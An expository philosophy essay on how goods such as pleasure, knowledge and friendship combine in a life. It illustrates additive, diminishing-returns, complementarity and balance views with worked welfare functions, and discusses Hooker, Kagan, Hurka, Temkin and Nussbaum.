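# Complementarity, diminishing returns and balance among the components of a good life

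## How goods can combine in a life

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The usual candidates for its components include pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement. Suppose one life contains a great deal of pleasure and hardly any knowledge, and another contains a moderate amount of each. Anyone who counts both goods as components needs a view about how they combine to say which life is better. Enough pleasure may make up for the missing knowledge. Pleasure may also matter less once a life is full of it, or more when other goods accompany it, and an even spread of goods may be good in itself.

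Many things benefit a person without being components of her well-being. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) calls something non-derivatively good for a person if it raises her well-being independently of anything else it brings into her life, and derivatively good if it helps only by leading to something non-derivatively good. His example of a derivative good is mint chocolate chip ice cream, which benefits the eater through the pleasure it gives. Some goods plausibly benefit a person in both ways. A friendship, for example, may be good in itself and also a steady source of enjoyment. The distinction prevents double counting, since counting both the ice cream and the pleasure of eating it would count the same benefit twice.

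Theories of well-being differ over what the components are:

- Hedonists hold that only pleasure is non-derivatively good for a person and only pain non-derivatively bad.
- Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want if she knew more.
- Life-satisfaction theorists look to her attitude towards her life as a whole.
- Objective-list theorists accept several goods; *The Elements of Well-Being* describes them as agreeing with hedonists about pleasure and adding such things as friendship and knowledge of important matters.
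- Perfectionists place the good in human excellences, and on some versions explain its goodness by the perfecting of human nature.
- Hybrid theorists, in the account that Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, gives, make well-being depend partly on the objective value of what a life contains and partly on the person's own evaluation of it.

The boundaries between theories of well-being are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats the division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories as standard, and counts perfectionism as a way of explaining what belongs on the objective list. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are a type of desire theory, based on desires about one's life as a whole.

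### The welfare function

A list of the components of a good life does not settle how they combine. A pluralist, who accepts at least two components, might add objective goods such as knowledge to pleasure because she cannot believe that a life of mindless pleasure is ideal. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, points out that this may not help her, because the value of sufficiently intense pleasures could still make up for everything the life lacks. To rule that out, she needs a claim about how the goods combine. *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* claims that philosophers have not adequately addressed the mathematical structure of pluralist theories, and argues that the simplest version fails.

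A welfare function is a rule that takes the amounts of the components in a life and returns how well the life goes for the person. With two components, in amounts x and y, it can be written as W(x, y). The marginal value of a component is how much well-being one more unit of it adds, given what the life already contains. A component has diminishing returns when its marginal value falls as its own amount rises. The total it can contribute may or may not be limited. For example, the square root of x grows ever more slowly but eventually passes any number, whereas x/(1 + x) never reaches 1. Pummer describes the second possibility for goods other than pleasure, where every addition still contributes something but the total stays under a finite limit.

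Two components are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and perfect substitutes if the rate of exchange is constant, so that (say) two units of friendship always replace one of knowledge. They are complements if more of one raises the marginal value of the other. They are separable if the contribution of each does not depend on how much of the other the life contains. Two components can be both substitutes and complements. If the value of a life is W = xy, where x and y are the amounts of two goods, a life with 5 units of each scores 25, and so does a life with 2.5 of one and 10 of the other. More of one good makes up for less of the other, and each also raises the other's marginal value.

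All of this assumes that both the amounts and the result are numbers. Hedonists have proposed ways to measure pleasure, and Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, lists how many pleasures a life contains, how long they last and how intense they are. For knowledge, he mentions how widely its content extends and how many other items of knowledge it explains. These are harder to turn into a scale, and the choice of units can affect the answer. Pummer acknowledges that several philosophers, including Ruth Chang and Larry Temkin, doubt whether goodness fits on a single number line. The numbers below are best read as a way of making the structures exact.

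### Dividing ten units

Suppose a person has 10 units of effort, and each unit produces one unit of x or one unit of y. If she wastes none of it, she can have any combination where x + y = 10. Her feasible set is every combination possible with her time, resources and abilities, including those that waste some effort.

If the welfare function is W = x + 1.1y, each unit she moves from x to y adds 0.1 to W, however many she has already moved. She should therefore move all of them. The best life has no x and 10 units of y, and scores 11, against 10.5 for an even split. Economists call this a corner solution, a best choice that puts everything into one component and leaves the others at their minimum. The same corner is best for any weight on y above 1, even 1.001. Below 1, the opposite corner is best, and at exactly 1 every split is equally good.

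Now give both components diminishing returns, with W = √x + 1.1√y. The marginal value of x is 1/(2√x) and that of y is 1.1/(2√y). As long as one is higher than the other she gains by moving effort towards it, so at the best point the two are equal. That happens when √y = 1.1√x, or y = 1.21x, which gives about 4.5 units of x and 5.5 of y. The same 10 per cent advantage that claimed the whole budget under the linear function now moves half a unit away from an even split. If the weight on y were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the best split would be about 5.5 and 4.5, a shift of one unit where the linear function would have reversed the entire allocation. (An optimizer with slightly wrong weights therefore does far less damage here.)

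When W = xy, the best split is 5 and 5, because y = 10 − x and x(10 − x) is largest at x = 5. When W = min(x, y), the life is only as good as its scarcer component. The best split is again 5 and 5, because any unit beyond the smaller amount adds nothing.

| Welfare function | Best split (x, y) | W at best split | W at (5, 5) | W at (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1.1y | 0, 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 11 |
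| √x + 1.1√y | 4.5, 5.5 | 4.701 | 4.696 | 3.479 |
| xy | 5, 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| min(x, y) | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because each function has its own scale. The functions differ more in the last column than in their best splits. Under the square roots, the life with no x has about three quarters of the value of the best life, while under the product or the minimum it has no value.

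### Three reasons for a mixed life

Three of these functions favour a mixture, but they do not all express the same idea, and there is a further idea that none of them was designed to express.

With the square roots, each additional unit of a good adds less than the one before. The fourth unit of y adds more than the ninth, whatever the amount of x. The components are separable, so someone who discovers that she has much more friendship than she thought has no reason to revise her view of what another unit of knowledge would add. Her only reason to mix the two goods is that the early units of each add more than the later ones.

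If the value of a life is the product of two goods, x and y, then the marginal value of x is y, so having more of one good raises the worth of the other. An extra unit of x adds 2 to a life with 2 units of y and 8 to a life with 8. When y is fixed, the tenth unit of x adds as much as the first, so there are no diminishing returns.

A third idea is balance, the view that evenness is good in itself, so the pattern of a life matters as well as the goods in it. A simple formula is W = x + y − k|x − y|, the total amount of two goods minus a penalty for the gap between them. With k = ½, the even life (5, 5) scores 10, the life (2, 8) scores 7 and the life (10, 0) scores 5. Adding a unit to the smaller amount raises W by 1.5, while adding one to the larger raises it by only 0.5. This looks like both diminishing returns and complementarity, which is probably why people confuse the three ideas.

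With a larger penalty, a gain in one good can make a life worse even when no other good is lost. If k = 2, a person who goes from (5, 5) to (5, 6) drops from 10 to 9. This cannot happen with the square roots or the product. But the formulas alone do not always show which idea lies behind them. With k = 1, the penalty formula equals twice the minimum of x and y. Two people who accept that function agree about every case, but one might accept it because she thinks each good is useless without its partner, as a left shoe is without a right one, and the other because she thinks unevenness spoils a life. Hurka's "balancing" view, on which a good has greater relative value when a person has had less of it than of another, also fits both the square roots and the product.

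### From the sum to the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to a single family, which economists developed to describe how firms combine labour and capital. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, traces it to a paper of 1961 by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow. For two components it is

W = (a·x^ρ + b·y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the weights a and b add up to 1 and ρ (rho) is a number no greater than 1. At ρ = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product x^a·y^b, and as ρ falls without limit it becomes the minimum. The square-root function is in the family too, at ρ = ½, because squaring a positive score changes the numbers but not the order in which lives rank.

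The constant elasticity of substitution family is named after the quantity σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily the best mix responds to costs. If x becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to y, the best ratio of y to x rises by about σ per cent. The demand formulas in *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions* (Rutherford, 2002) give the best mix for any σ. When both goods cost the same, the formulas reduce to y/x = (b/a)^σ. If b is 10 per cent larger than a, the best ratio of y to x is 1.1 when σ is 1 and about 2.6 when σ is 10.

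Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, use the same family for indices that combine goods such as income, health and education. They explain its shape through the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person could give up for an extra unit of another without being worse off. With equal weights, that rate is (y/x)^(1−ρ) units of y per unit of x. The last column below gives the rate for someone with 2 units of x and 8 of y. It holds for small exchanges, so a rate of 16 means the person could give up 0.16 units of y for an extra 0.01 units of x.

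| ρ | σ | Best split of 10 units if b = 1.1a | Units of y per unit of x at (2, 8), equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | infinite | 0, 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.8, 7.2 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5, 5.5 | 2 |
| 0 (product) | 1 | 4.8, 5.2 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4.9, 5.1 | 16 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0 | 5, 5 | unlimited |

The best split includes more than one good as soon as ρ drops below 1, and most of the shift towards an even split happens before ρ falls to one half. Recommending a mixed life in this example therefore doesn't require claiming that goods are very poor substitutes for one another.

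When ρ is above 0, a life with none of one component can still be fairly good. For example, at ρ = ½ with equal weights, (0, 10) scores 2.5, compared with 5 for the even life. When ρ is 0 or below, a life with none of one component scores zero, no matter how much it has of the other. If ρ were greater than 1, the function would curve the other way, and the best choice on a straight-line budget would again be a corner, this time even with equal weights.

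This family is limited as a picture of a life because it uses the same σ for every pair of components. Decancq and Lugo see no reason why years of good health should replace years of education exactly as easily as they replace income. One remedy they describe is to nest the formula, combining some components first with one value of ρ and then combining the results with another. They also transform each amount, for instance with a logarithm, before it enters the formula, which keeps the diminishing returns to each good separate from the substitutability between goods. Most of the indices they review instead rescale each indicator linearly and take an average, which makes the rescaled dimensions perfect substitutes.

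### The feasible set

So far, gaining one unit of x has always meant giving up one unit of y. If that rate varies, the same linear function can lead to a mix instead of a corner. Suppose the possible combinations are those with x² + y² ≤ 100, a quarter-circle of radius 10, and keep W = x + 1.1y. Someone at the old corner, with no x and 10 units of y, can now give up a tenth of a unit of y and get about 1.4 units of x. Her score rises from 11 to 12.3. Each further exchange gives her less x for the same amount of y. Her score peaks at 14.9, with about 6.7 of x and 7.4 of y, where she would have to give up y at a rate of 1/1.1 units per extra unit of x. She ends with a mixed life, although her welfare function has no diminishing returns, no complementarity and no reward for balance.

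In some pursuits, by contrast, divided effort achieves little: a person who splits her years between the violin and mathematics may end up mediocre at both. Let the possible combinations be those with √x + √y ≤ √10. She can still reach 10 units of either good alone, but an even split yields only 2.5 of each. On the linear function, all y now scores 11 and the even split 5.25. On the square-root function, a mixture scored highest under the straight-line budget, but now all y scores 3.48 and the even split 3.32. The product is still highest for a mixture, because a life with only one of the goods scores zero.

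A linear objective therefore makes a corner unavoidable only when the trade-off is constant or specialising brings increasing returns. Where the frontier bows outward, the outcome depends on how sharply it bows and how far apart the weights are, and on the quarter-circle any two positive weights give a mixture. So the fact that good lives are usually mixed does not establish that goods do not simply add up, because the mixture may reflect only what people are able to get.

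### Causes and value

The quarter-circle can represent the combinations of pleasure and knowledge that a person can get by dividing 100 hours between music, which brings pleasure, and study, which brings knowledge. If each good grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, 25 hours of music yield 5 units of pleasure, and 100 hours yield only 10. The possible combinations of pleasure (x) and knowledge (y) are then those with x² + y² ≤ 100. A person with the linear function W = x + 1.1y would maximize W by spending about 45 hours on music and 55 on study.

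For a second person, every hour is as productive as the last, so 100 hours yield 100 units of either good, but her welfare function is √x + 1.1√y. She too should spend about 45 hours on music and 55 on study, so an observer could not tell the two people apart from a record of their time.

The first person has diminishing returns in causes, because her tenth hour of music gives less pleasure than her first, though each unit of pleasure adds the same value to her life. The second person has diminishing returns in value. Her tenth hour is as pleasant as her first, but the tenth unit of pleasure adds less to her life. Only diminishing returns in value are a feature of the welfare function. If the first person found a supply of new music that kept every hour as fresh as the first, while study remained as slow as before, she would have reason to cut her study from 55 hours to less than half an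 hour. The new music would give the second person no such reason, because her hours of music were already equally pleasant.

The same distinction applies to complementarity. Knowing some harmony may increase the pleasure a person gets from an hour of music. This causal effect enlarges the feasible set, and someone who thinks that pleasure and knowledge simply add up can accept it. To hold that the two are complements in the sense defined earlier, she would have to think that the same amount of pleasure is worth more in a life with more knowledge.

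Much of the statistical work on happiness concerns its causes. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, describe the standard model in happiness economics as a linear equation relating reported well-being to a person's social and economic circumstances. They note that philosophers want to define well-being rather than find what determines it. A straight line in such an equation is no evidence that the components of a good life are perfect substitutes, because income and employment are largely means of getting those components and at most partly components themselves. If reported satisfaction rose more slowly at higher incomes, the equation would not show whether this was because extra money buys less and less pleasure or because extra pleasure adds less and less to a life.

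## The view that goods simply add up

An additivist holds that how well a life goes is the sum of the separate contributions its components make. The linear version uses a function such as W = x + 1.1y. A looser version allows diminishing returns, as with the square roots, so long as each good's contribution does not depend on the other goods.

The view fits much ordinary thinking. A person who gives up a close friendship for her career has lost something even if she chose rightly. An additivist can explain this by saying that the friendship was worth a certain amount and the career was worth more. *Pluralism About Well-Being* (Lin 2014) starts from the claim that whenever someone feels a pleasure, she gains something at exactly the times when she feels it. Lin uses this claim to argue that there is more than one basic good or bad, but it also fits an additive view, on which a pleasure adds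 its amount whatever else the life contains. The claim counts against a view on which goods are strictly multiplied, because pleasure would then add nothing to a life without friendship. It leaves open whether the gain is always the same size.

A sum is also easy to specify. With five components at ten levels each, an additive rule needs 50 numbers, one for each level of each component. A rule that scores every combination separately needs 100,000. Nobody could work out that many by reflection, so anyone who wants to compare lives has a practical reason to start with addition and give it up only where it fails.

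### Hooker's list and test

The philosopher Brad Hooker argues in *The Elements of Well-Being* that well-being has five components: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. On his view, an achievement is more significant if it is extended and difficult. Knowledge is more important if it explains a lot, although Hooker ranks knowing important facts about oneself above knowing general truths of physics. A person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, chooses among them by her own value judgements, and has considered those judgements at least once. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) gives almost the same list.

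Hooker tests whether something belongs on the list by imagining two lives for one person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. If the life with more of it is no better for her, the candidate is not an element of well-being. If that life is better, he looks for the best explanation of why, because the extra amount may have brought other goods with it.

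He then argues that this rival explanation fails for each of four goods. Extra pleasure can come from a trivial achievement, a false belief or a satisfied urge, so it need not bring anything else of value. A person can lose her friends through achieving something, and she may die without learning that she succeeded. Knowledge sometimes spoils a pleasure or a friendship. Autonomy leads to missed opportunities and failed projects as well as successes. Since none of these goods has to bring the others with it, Hooker concludes that each benefits a person in itself.

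Friendship needs a different argument, because keeping a friend for decades is itself an achievement. Hooker holds that each element has diminishing marginal benefit. If friendship were only a kind of achievement, a first friendship would add little to a life already full of achievements. He thinks it would add a great deal, so friendship must be a separate element.

Hooker leaves appreciating beauty and living morally off the list. He thinks that if beauty is a matter of taste, appreciating it helps a person only through other goods, such as pleasure; if beauty is objective, appreciating it is perhaps a kind of important knowledge. He applies a "sympathy test" to living morally. We feel sorry for people who lack friends or pleasure and have nothing to make up for it, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives. He concludes only tentatively that living morally doesn't belong on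 the list, since something else, such as blame, might be blocking the sympathy.

A published reply, *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, accepts the comparison of two lives and all five elements, but adds both of the goods that Hooker rejects. It argues that a work of art can improve a life by causing sadness, awe or horror, none of which need be a pleasure. It also objects that immoral people are sometimes pitied, as when unhappiness or mental illness drives them to immoral acts. Finally, it applies Hooker's argument about friendship to beauty, arguing that a life full of other goods but with no appreciation of beauty would gain greatly from even a little. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows a lot of physics and no history might also gain greatly from a little history, even though both belong to the same good, knowledge.

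This dispute matters little for a linear additivist. If a unit of beauty has the same weight as a unit of knowledge, the total is the same whether they count as one component or two. With diminishing returns, the total depends on how they are counted. Under the square roots, 8 units of a single component contribute about 2.8, while 4 units of each of two components contribute 4.

Hooker has since refined the list. In *Fittingness and well-being* (2024), he argues that even joy based on false beliefs can add to well-being. In *Deep personal relationships, value, merit, and change*, he counts close relationships as an element of well-being only if the person's affection is merited. An additivist can accept this condition, because it narrows what counts as friendship without making a friendship's worth depend on how much pleasure or knowledge the life contains.

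Hooker calls the elements of well-being "separable", meaning that each benefits a person even if she lacks the others. He argues at length against the view that goods benefit a person only in combination. But separability in this sense is weaker than the claim that a good's contribution never depends on the other goods. If well-being is W = x + y + xy, where x and y are the amounts of two goods, each good has value alone, but a unit of x adds 1 when there is no y and 9 when there are 8 units of y. One could therefore accept everything Hooker says about separability and still deny that goods simply add up. His claim about diminishing benefit also commits him to rejecting the linear version of that view.

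### Explaining the mixed life by its causes

An additivist can explain the appeal of a mixed life by how activities produce goods, without giving the mixture any value of its own. The simplest explanation is fatigue. Suppose each of a researcher's first six hours of work in a day produces 1 unit of knowledge, and each later hour produces only 0.2. An hour with friends always gives her 0.8 units of friendship. If both goods have equal weight, ten hours of research yield 6.8 units and ten hours with friends yield 8, but six hours of research followed by four with friends yield 9.2. Satiation works in a similar way, as when a tenth hour of music gives less pleasure than the first. But satiation alone is a reason only to vary one's pleasures. It gives a reason to pursue other components of a good life only if new pleasures also run short.

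Goods also help produce one another. Suppose a person divides 10 hours between friends and research, and each research hour produces one unit of achievement plus 0.2 units for every hour she spends with friends. If she spends t hours with friends, her achievement is (10 − t)(1 + 0.2t). This peaks at 11.25 when t = 2.5, compared with 10 if she never sees her friends, so even someone who cared only about achievement should spend a quarter of her time with friends. If each hour with friends is also worth one unit in itself, the best division is five hours each, which gives a total of 15, compared with 10 if she spends all her time on either one.

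Insurance against loss is a less secure explanation. Suppose a project that would be worth 10 units has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing, so its expected worth is 8. Two independent projects worth 5 units each, with the same risk, also have an expected worth of 8. Dividing effort between them cuts the chance of ending with nothing from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, but a person who maximizes expected well-being on a linear function gains nothing from that alone. She needs a further reason to divide her effort, such as the risk that losing everything at once would leave her unable to start again. If that lowers her well-being by another 5 units, the single project has an expected worth of 7 and the pair 7.8.

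If these causes fully explain why a mixed life appeals to people, it should lose its appeal for someone who never tires, works equally well alone and cannot lose what she has. This is hard to test by intuition, because everyone who considers such a person formed their preferences while living with fatigue, boredom and loss.

### When trade-offs are constant

The linear view has an uncomfortable result for a person like that if she can always exchange one good for another at the same rate. Suppose she has 10 units of effort to divide among Hooker's five goods, and four of them have a weight of 1 while achievement has a weight of 1.01. She does best to put all her effort into achievement and have only the minimum of friendship, knowledge, pleasure and autonomy that she cannot avoid. Her life then scores 10.1, compared with 10.02 for an even split.

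A plain sum also lets trivial goods outweigh great ones. If a minor nightly pleasure adds 0.001 and a deep friendship adds 10, the pleasures equal the friendship after 10,000 nights, or about 27 years. Hooker suggests in *The Elements of Well-Being* that some passive pleasures may be "lexically inferior", meaning that no amount of them is worth choosing over a significant amount of a better good. No linear function with a positive weight on each good can represent such a ranking.

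Additivists have two replies to the problem of the one-good life. The first is that human lives never meet the condition, because people tire, get bored and need one another. This is true of most lives, but a one-good life can also be best when specialising brings increasing returns, as it may for a concert violinist. The reply also concerns only which lives are possible, so it will not satisfy a critic who thinks that the function ranks the imaginary lives wrongly.

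The other reply is to accept that the specialised life would be best for someone who could exchange goods at a constant rate. An additivist can say that we misjudge this life because we picture a lonely obsessive, whose loneliness is unpleasant and would already have lowered her total. The additivist can also agree that a life without friends lacks something, but hold that something else could make up for it. Hooker's remark about sympathy is consistent with this, since he says that we pity people who lack a good when they have no greater amount of another to compensate.

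The small margin in the example is less damaging to the additive view than it first seems. When the weights are almost equal, the specialised life wins by only 0.08, and the additivist can call the two lives nearly tied. If achievement had a weight of 2, the specialised life would score 20 and the even one 12, but achievement would then be worth twice as much as anything else she could get. The additive view also implies that losing her last friendship is no worse for her than losing one of many, which remains hard to accept.

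### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, raised a different objection, to the use of comparisons between two cases in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates the method with a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

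According to Kagan, this inference assumes that a factor that matters in one pair of cases must matter in every pair. That would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor, but he sees no reason to think it is. The same reasoning would yield the opposite conclusion if applied to another pair of cases in which killing does seem far worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

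Hooker's comparison of two lives has the same form. The table below gives the gain from one more unit of x in a life that already has 5 units of x, for different amounts of y.

| Welfare function | Gain with no y | Gain with 5 units of y | Gain with 8 units of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y + xy | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| xy | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| min(x, y) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With 8 units of y, the life with more x is better under all four functions. The comparison correctly identifies x as a component, but it does not show whether the goods add up. Negative results are less reliable. Under the minimum function, someone who started with 5 units of each good and added more x would find the life no better, and would wrongly exclude x. Kagan's objection therefore does little to weaken Hooker's case for the five goods he includes. It is a stronger objection to his rule that a candidate is "definitely"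 not an element if the life with more of it is no better.

Some of the objection's force comes from features specific to morality. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes a situation better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. But this is a view about which situations are better overall. A vicious person's happiness may still be good for her, even if the world would be better if she were miserable. To extend the objection to well-being, a critic needs a case where a good's value to the person who has it depends on her other goods.

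Brown also thinks that Kagan's target is only a naive form of addition, in which the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values. On that rule, a fact combined with itself would be worth twice as much as it is worth, so every fact would have to be worth zero. The error is double counting. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because each includes the weaker fact that she is virtuous or happy. If we count each such part only once, addition fits even the Kantian view. Suppose the four combinations have these values:

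- virtuous and happy: 10
- virtuous and unhappy: 4
- vicious and happy: 1
- vicious and unhappy: 3

We can then give "virtuous or happy" a value of 3, "virtuous or unhappy" 5, "vicious or happy" 2, and "vicious or unhappy" −4. Three of these facts are true of each person, and their values add up to the right total. For the virtuous and happy person, the sum is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. This keeps the total additive, but only by adding up either-or facts. An additivist about well-being makes a bolder claim, because he adds up amounts of pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

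Schwarz's *Is value additive?*, a blog post that he presents as tentative, defends the additive view by extending the list of goods. He likes cycling and likes music but dislikes having both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus, which the original list left out. In the Kantian case, the list left out people getting what they deserve. An additivist could likewise treat W = x + y + xy as a sum of three components, the third being the extra value of having x and y together. But this third component grows whenever x or y does, so another unit of x is still worth more in a life with more y, and the two goods are still complements.

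Schwarz answers the question "why addition?" by saying that the choice of operation matters less than separability, meaning that replacing one component with another always moves the value of the whole in the same direction. If separability holds, along with some technical assumptions that he admits can fail, the contributions add up on some scale. The product of two amounts is separable when both are positive, and because log(xy) = log x + log y, multiplying the amounts ranks lives the same way as adding their logarithms. Schwarz allows that a component's value might equal the logarithm of its amount. Someone who accepted addition in this sense would still divide ten units of effort between two goods.

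## The view that each good counts for less as it grows

An additivist who dislikes the one-good life can give each good diminishing returns and still add up the results. The welfare function then has the form W = f(x) + g(y), where f and g are curves that flatten as x and y grow. Whether those curves ever stop rising matters a great deal.

The table compares four curves, each of which gives the first unit of a good a value of 1.

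| Amount x | Square root: √x | Logarithm: log₂(1 + x) | Ceiling: 5x/(x + 4) | Threshold: x up to 4, then constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 13.3 | 4.998 | 4 |

The square root doubles whenever the amount quadruples. The logarithm rises by 1 whenever 1 + x doubles, so the steps from 1 to 3 units, from 3 to 7 and from 7 to 15 each add 1. Both grow without limit, whereas the third curve never reaches 5. The fourth curve rises by 1 for each of the first four units and then stays flat.

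Up to 16 units, the first three curves never differ by much more than half a unit. We could therefore hardly tell them apart using judgements about ordinary lives, although at 10,000 units the square-root curve gives 20 times as much value as the curve with a ceiling.

### A mixture of independent goods

Suppose a person divides 10 units of effort among five goods of equal weight, and each unit of effort produces one unit of a good. If the value of each good is the square root of its amount, putting all the effort into one good gives a total of 3.2, while putting 2 units into each gives 7.1, because the first units of each good add the most.

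Although the goods do not affect one another's worth, a change in one can still alter how much effort she should put into another. Suppose she can pursue only friendship and knowledge, and does best by spending 5 units of effort on each. If she is then given 6 units of friendship, each further unit of friendship adds less than before, so she should spend 2 units of effort on friendship and 8 on knowledge, ending with 8 units of each good.

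The curves differ in how much effort they allot to a minor good. If knowledge has 11 times the weight of friendship, the best split of 10 units under the logarithm gives them all to knowledge. Under the square root, friendship still gets about 0.08 units, because the curve's slope is infinite at zero. The threshold curve is a straight line up to 4 units, so a person with only 4 units of effort should put them all into whichever good has the higher weight, even if only slightly. With 10 units and five equally weighted goods, she can reach the maximum score of 10 by putting 2 units into each, or by putting 4, 4 and 2 units into three goods and none into the others.

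### Hurka on pleasure and pain

Hurka argues in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010) that pleasure has diminishing value, so an increase in an already intense pleasure adds less good than the same increase in a mild one. But he thinks an increase in pain is worse when the pain is already intense. In his survey of value theory, he illustrates this with one person in intense pain and two people whose pains are each just over half as intense. The two have more pain in total, but on this view relieving the one is more important. If the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, for example, a pain of 10 has a badness of 100, while two pains of 5.5 have a combined badness of 60.5.

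Kraut's review of *The Best Things in Life*, a later book by Hurka, describes a related argument. Suppose we can either reduce one person's pain from −10 to −9 or raise another person's pleasure from 9 to 10. Hurka thinks we should reduce the pain, and concludes that pain is a greater evil than pleasure is a good. Kraut objects that a duty to rescue could explain the choice. We may owe it to strangers to relieve their suffering without owing them help in having more fun, even if the two changes have equal value.

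Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, avoids that objection by leaving actions out. He imagines four worlds, each inhabited only by a man called Smith, with levels of −10, −1, 1 and 10. He asks whether the gap between the first two worlds matters more to how well Smith's life goes than the gap between the last two. Woodard doesn't find this easy to answer, because the numbers must stand for amounts of pleasure and pain, and we need a way to measure those amounts without already judging how good or bad they are. He compares half an hour in a warm bath with half an hour of being cold, and suspects that his judgement of their intensity reflects his judgement of their value.

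Even a clear answer would not settle the claim about pleasure. Suppose the value of pleasure rises in a straight line, and the badness of pain rises in a line twice as steep. Relieving the pain is still the better choice in Hurka's case, although pleasure has no diminishing returns. A more direct test would compare raising a faint pleasure from 1 to 2 with raising a strong one from 9 to 10. Pain may also need its own curve. The philosopher Adam Shriver, in a passage that the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes, argues that pleasure and pain are different types of experience and not opposite ends of one scale.

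Diminishing returns to the intensity of a pleasure don't by themselves make a mixed life best. Suppose an hour of music has an intensity of 4 and a value of √4, or 2, while an hour of study has a value of 2.2. If the tenth hour of each is as good as the first, a person with ten hours should spend them all on study. A mixture is better only if diminishing returns apply to the total pleasure in her life, so that an equally intense hour adds less when she has already had many.

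### Ceilings

Larry Temkin proposed a limit on value in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), though for whole outcomes rather than single lives. An outcome can be better or worse with respect to several ideals, such as utility, equality and perfection. On Temkin's Capped Model for Ideals, each ideal can contribute only up to a maximum amount to an outcome's goodness. Past a certain point, more utility cannot make up for a serious loss in the other ideals.

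Temkin used the model to explain why people resist what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Suppose utility and perfection can each contribute at most 100. The population with excellent lives might score 70 for utility and 90 for perfection, for a total of 160. If the larger population scores only 5 for perfection, its total cannot exceed 105, however many people it contains. Someone who accepts the model can still believe that every additional life worth living makes the outcome slightly better, provided that utility's contribution approaches its maximum without reaching it.

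Pummer compares the model with limits on how much the goods in one person's life can contribute to her well-being. Some pluralists think that no amount of mindless pleasure could make up for the absence of everything else. A ceiling on pleasure's contribution would help them defend this view. The square root and the logarithm would not, because both rise without limit, so they only increase the amount of pleasure needed to make up for that absence.

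The ceiling has a drawback, however. On the curve 5x/(x + 4), someone with 96 units of a good gets 4.8 units of well-being from it. Even a billion more units would add less than 0.2, while someone with none of the good would gain 0.2 from the first sixth of a unit. Pummer finds it implausible that huge differences should count for almost nothing in some lives when much smaller ones matter a great deal in others.

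A defender can reply that the critic is measuring the gain in knowledge rather than in well-being. A billion units is a vast gain in knowledge, but whether it is a vast gain in well-being is the point in dispute. This reply has some force, since anyone who accepts diminishing returns already thinks that equal amounts of a good can differ in value. But the square root still gives great value to a large enough gain, whereas a function with a ceiling implies that someone near the top cannot gain much from any amount.

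The defender might instead put the ceiling out of human reach. On the curve 1001x/(x + 1000), the first unit still adds 1, but the limit is 1,001. The first ten units together add 9.9, so the curve is almost straight over that range, and a good with a 10 per cent advantage in weight again gets all ten units of effort. Simply raising the ceiling removes the objection, but it also removes the reason for dividing effort among goods.

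A better choice is a curve that bends early and levels off late, such as one that follows the square root up to 10,000 units and only then approaches a limit. This favours a mixture of goods in ordinary lives and confines the objection to lives that nobody has led, though it cannot remove the objection altogether. If a good's contribution has no limit, enough of it can outweigh any fixed loss elsewhere, and if it has a limit, there is a point beyond which no gain, however large, adds much. A pluralist who wants to deny that enough mindless pleasure could make up for the loss of other goods has to accept such a limit, at least for pleasure.

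### Thresholds

A good might also stop adding value altogether. Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit once pain is gone, after which it can vary but not increase. People asked for their ideal amount of a good often choose a moderate one. They may think that more would add nothing, or they may worry about the downsides of having more.

Martha Nussbaum uses thresholds for a different purpose. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and later books, she lists ten central capabilities, things people should be able to do and be, such as living a life of normal length, having good health, forming attachments to others, playing and taking part in political choices. She argues that a just society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each, and that more of one does not excuse a lack of another. A government that leaves women exposed to violence therefore cannot make up for it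 with better schools.

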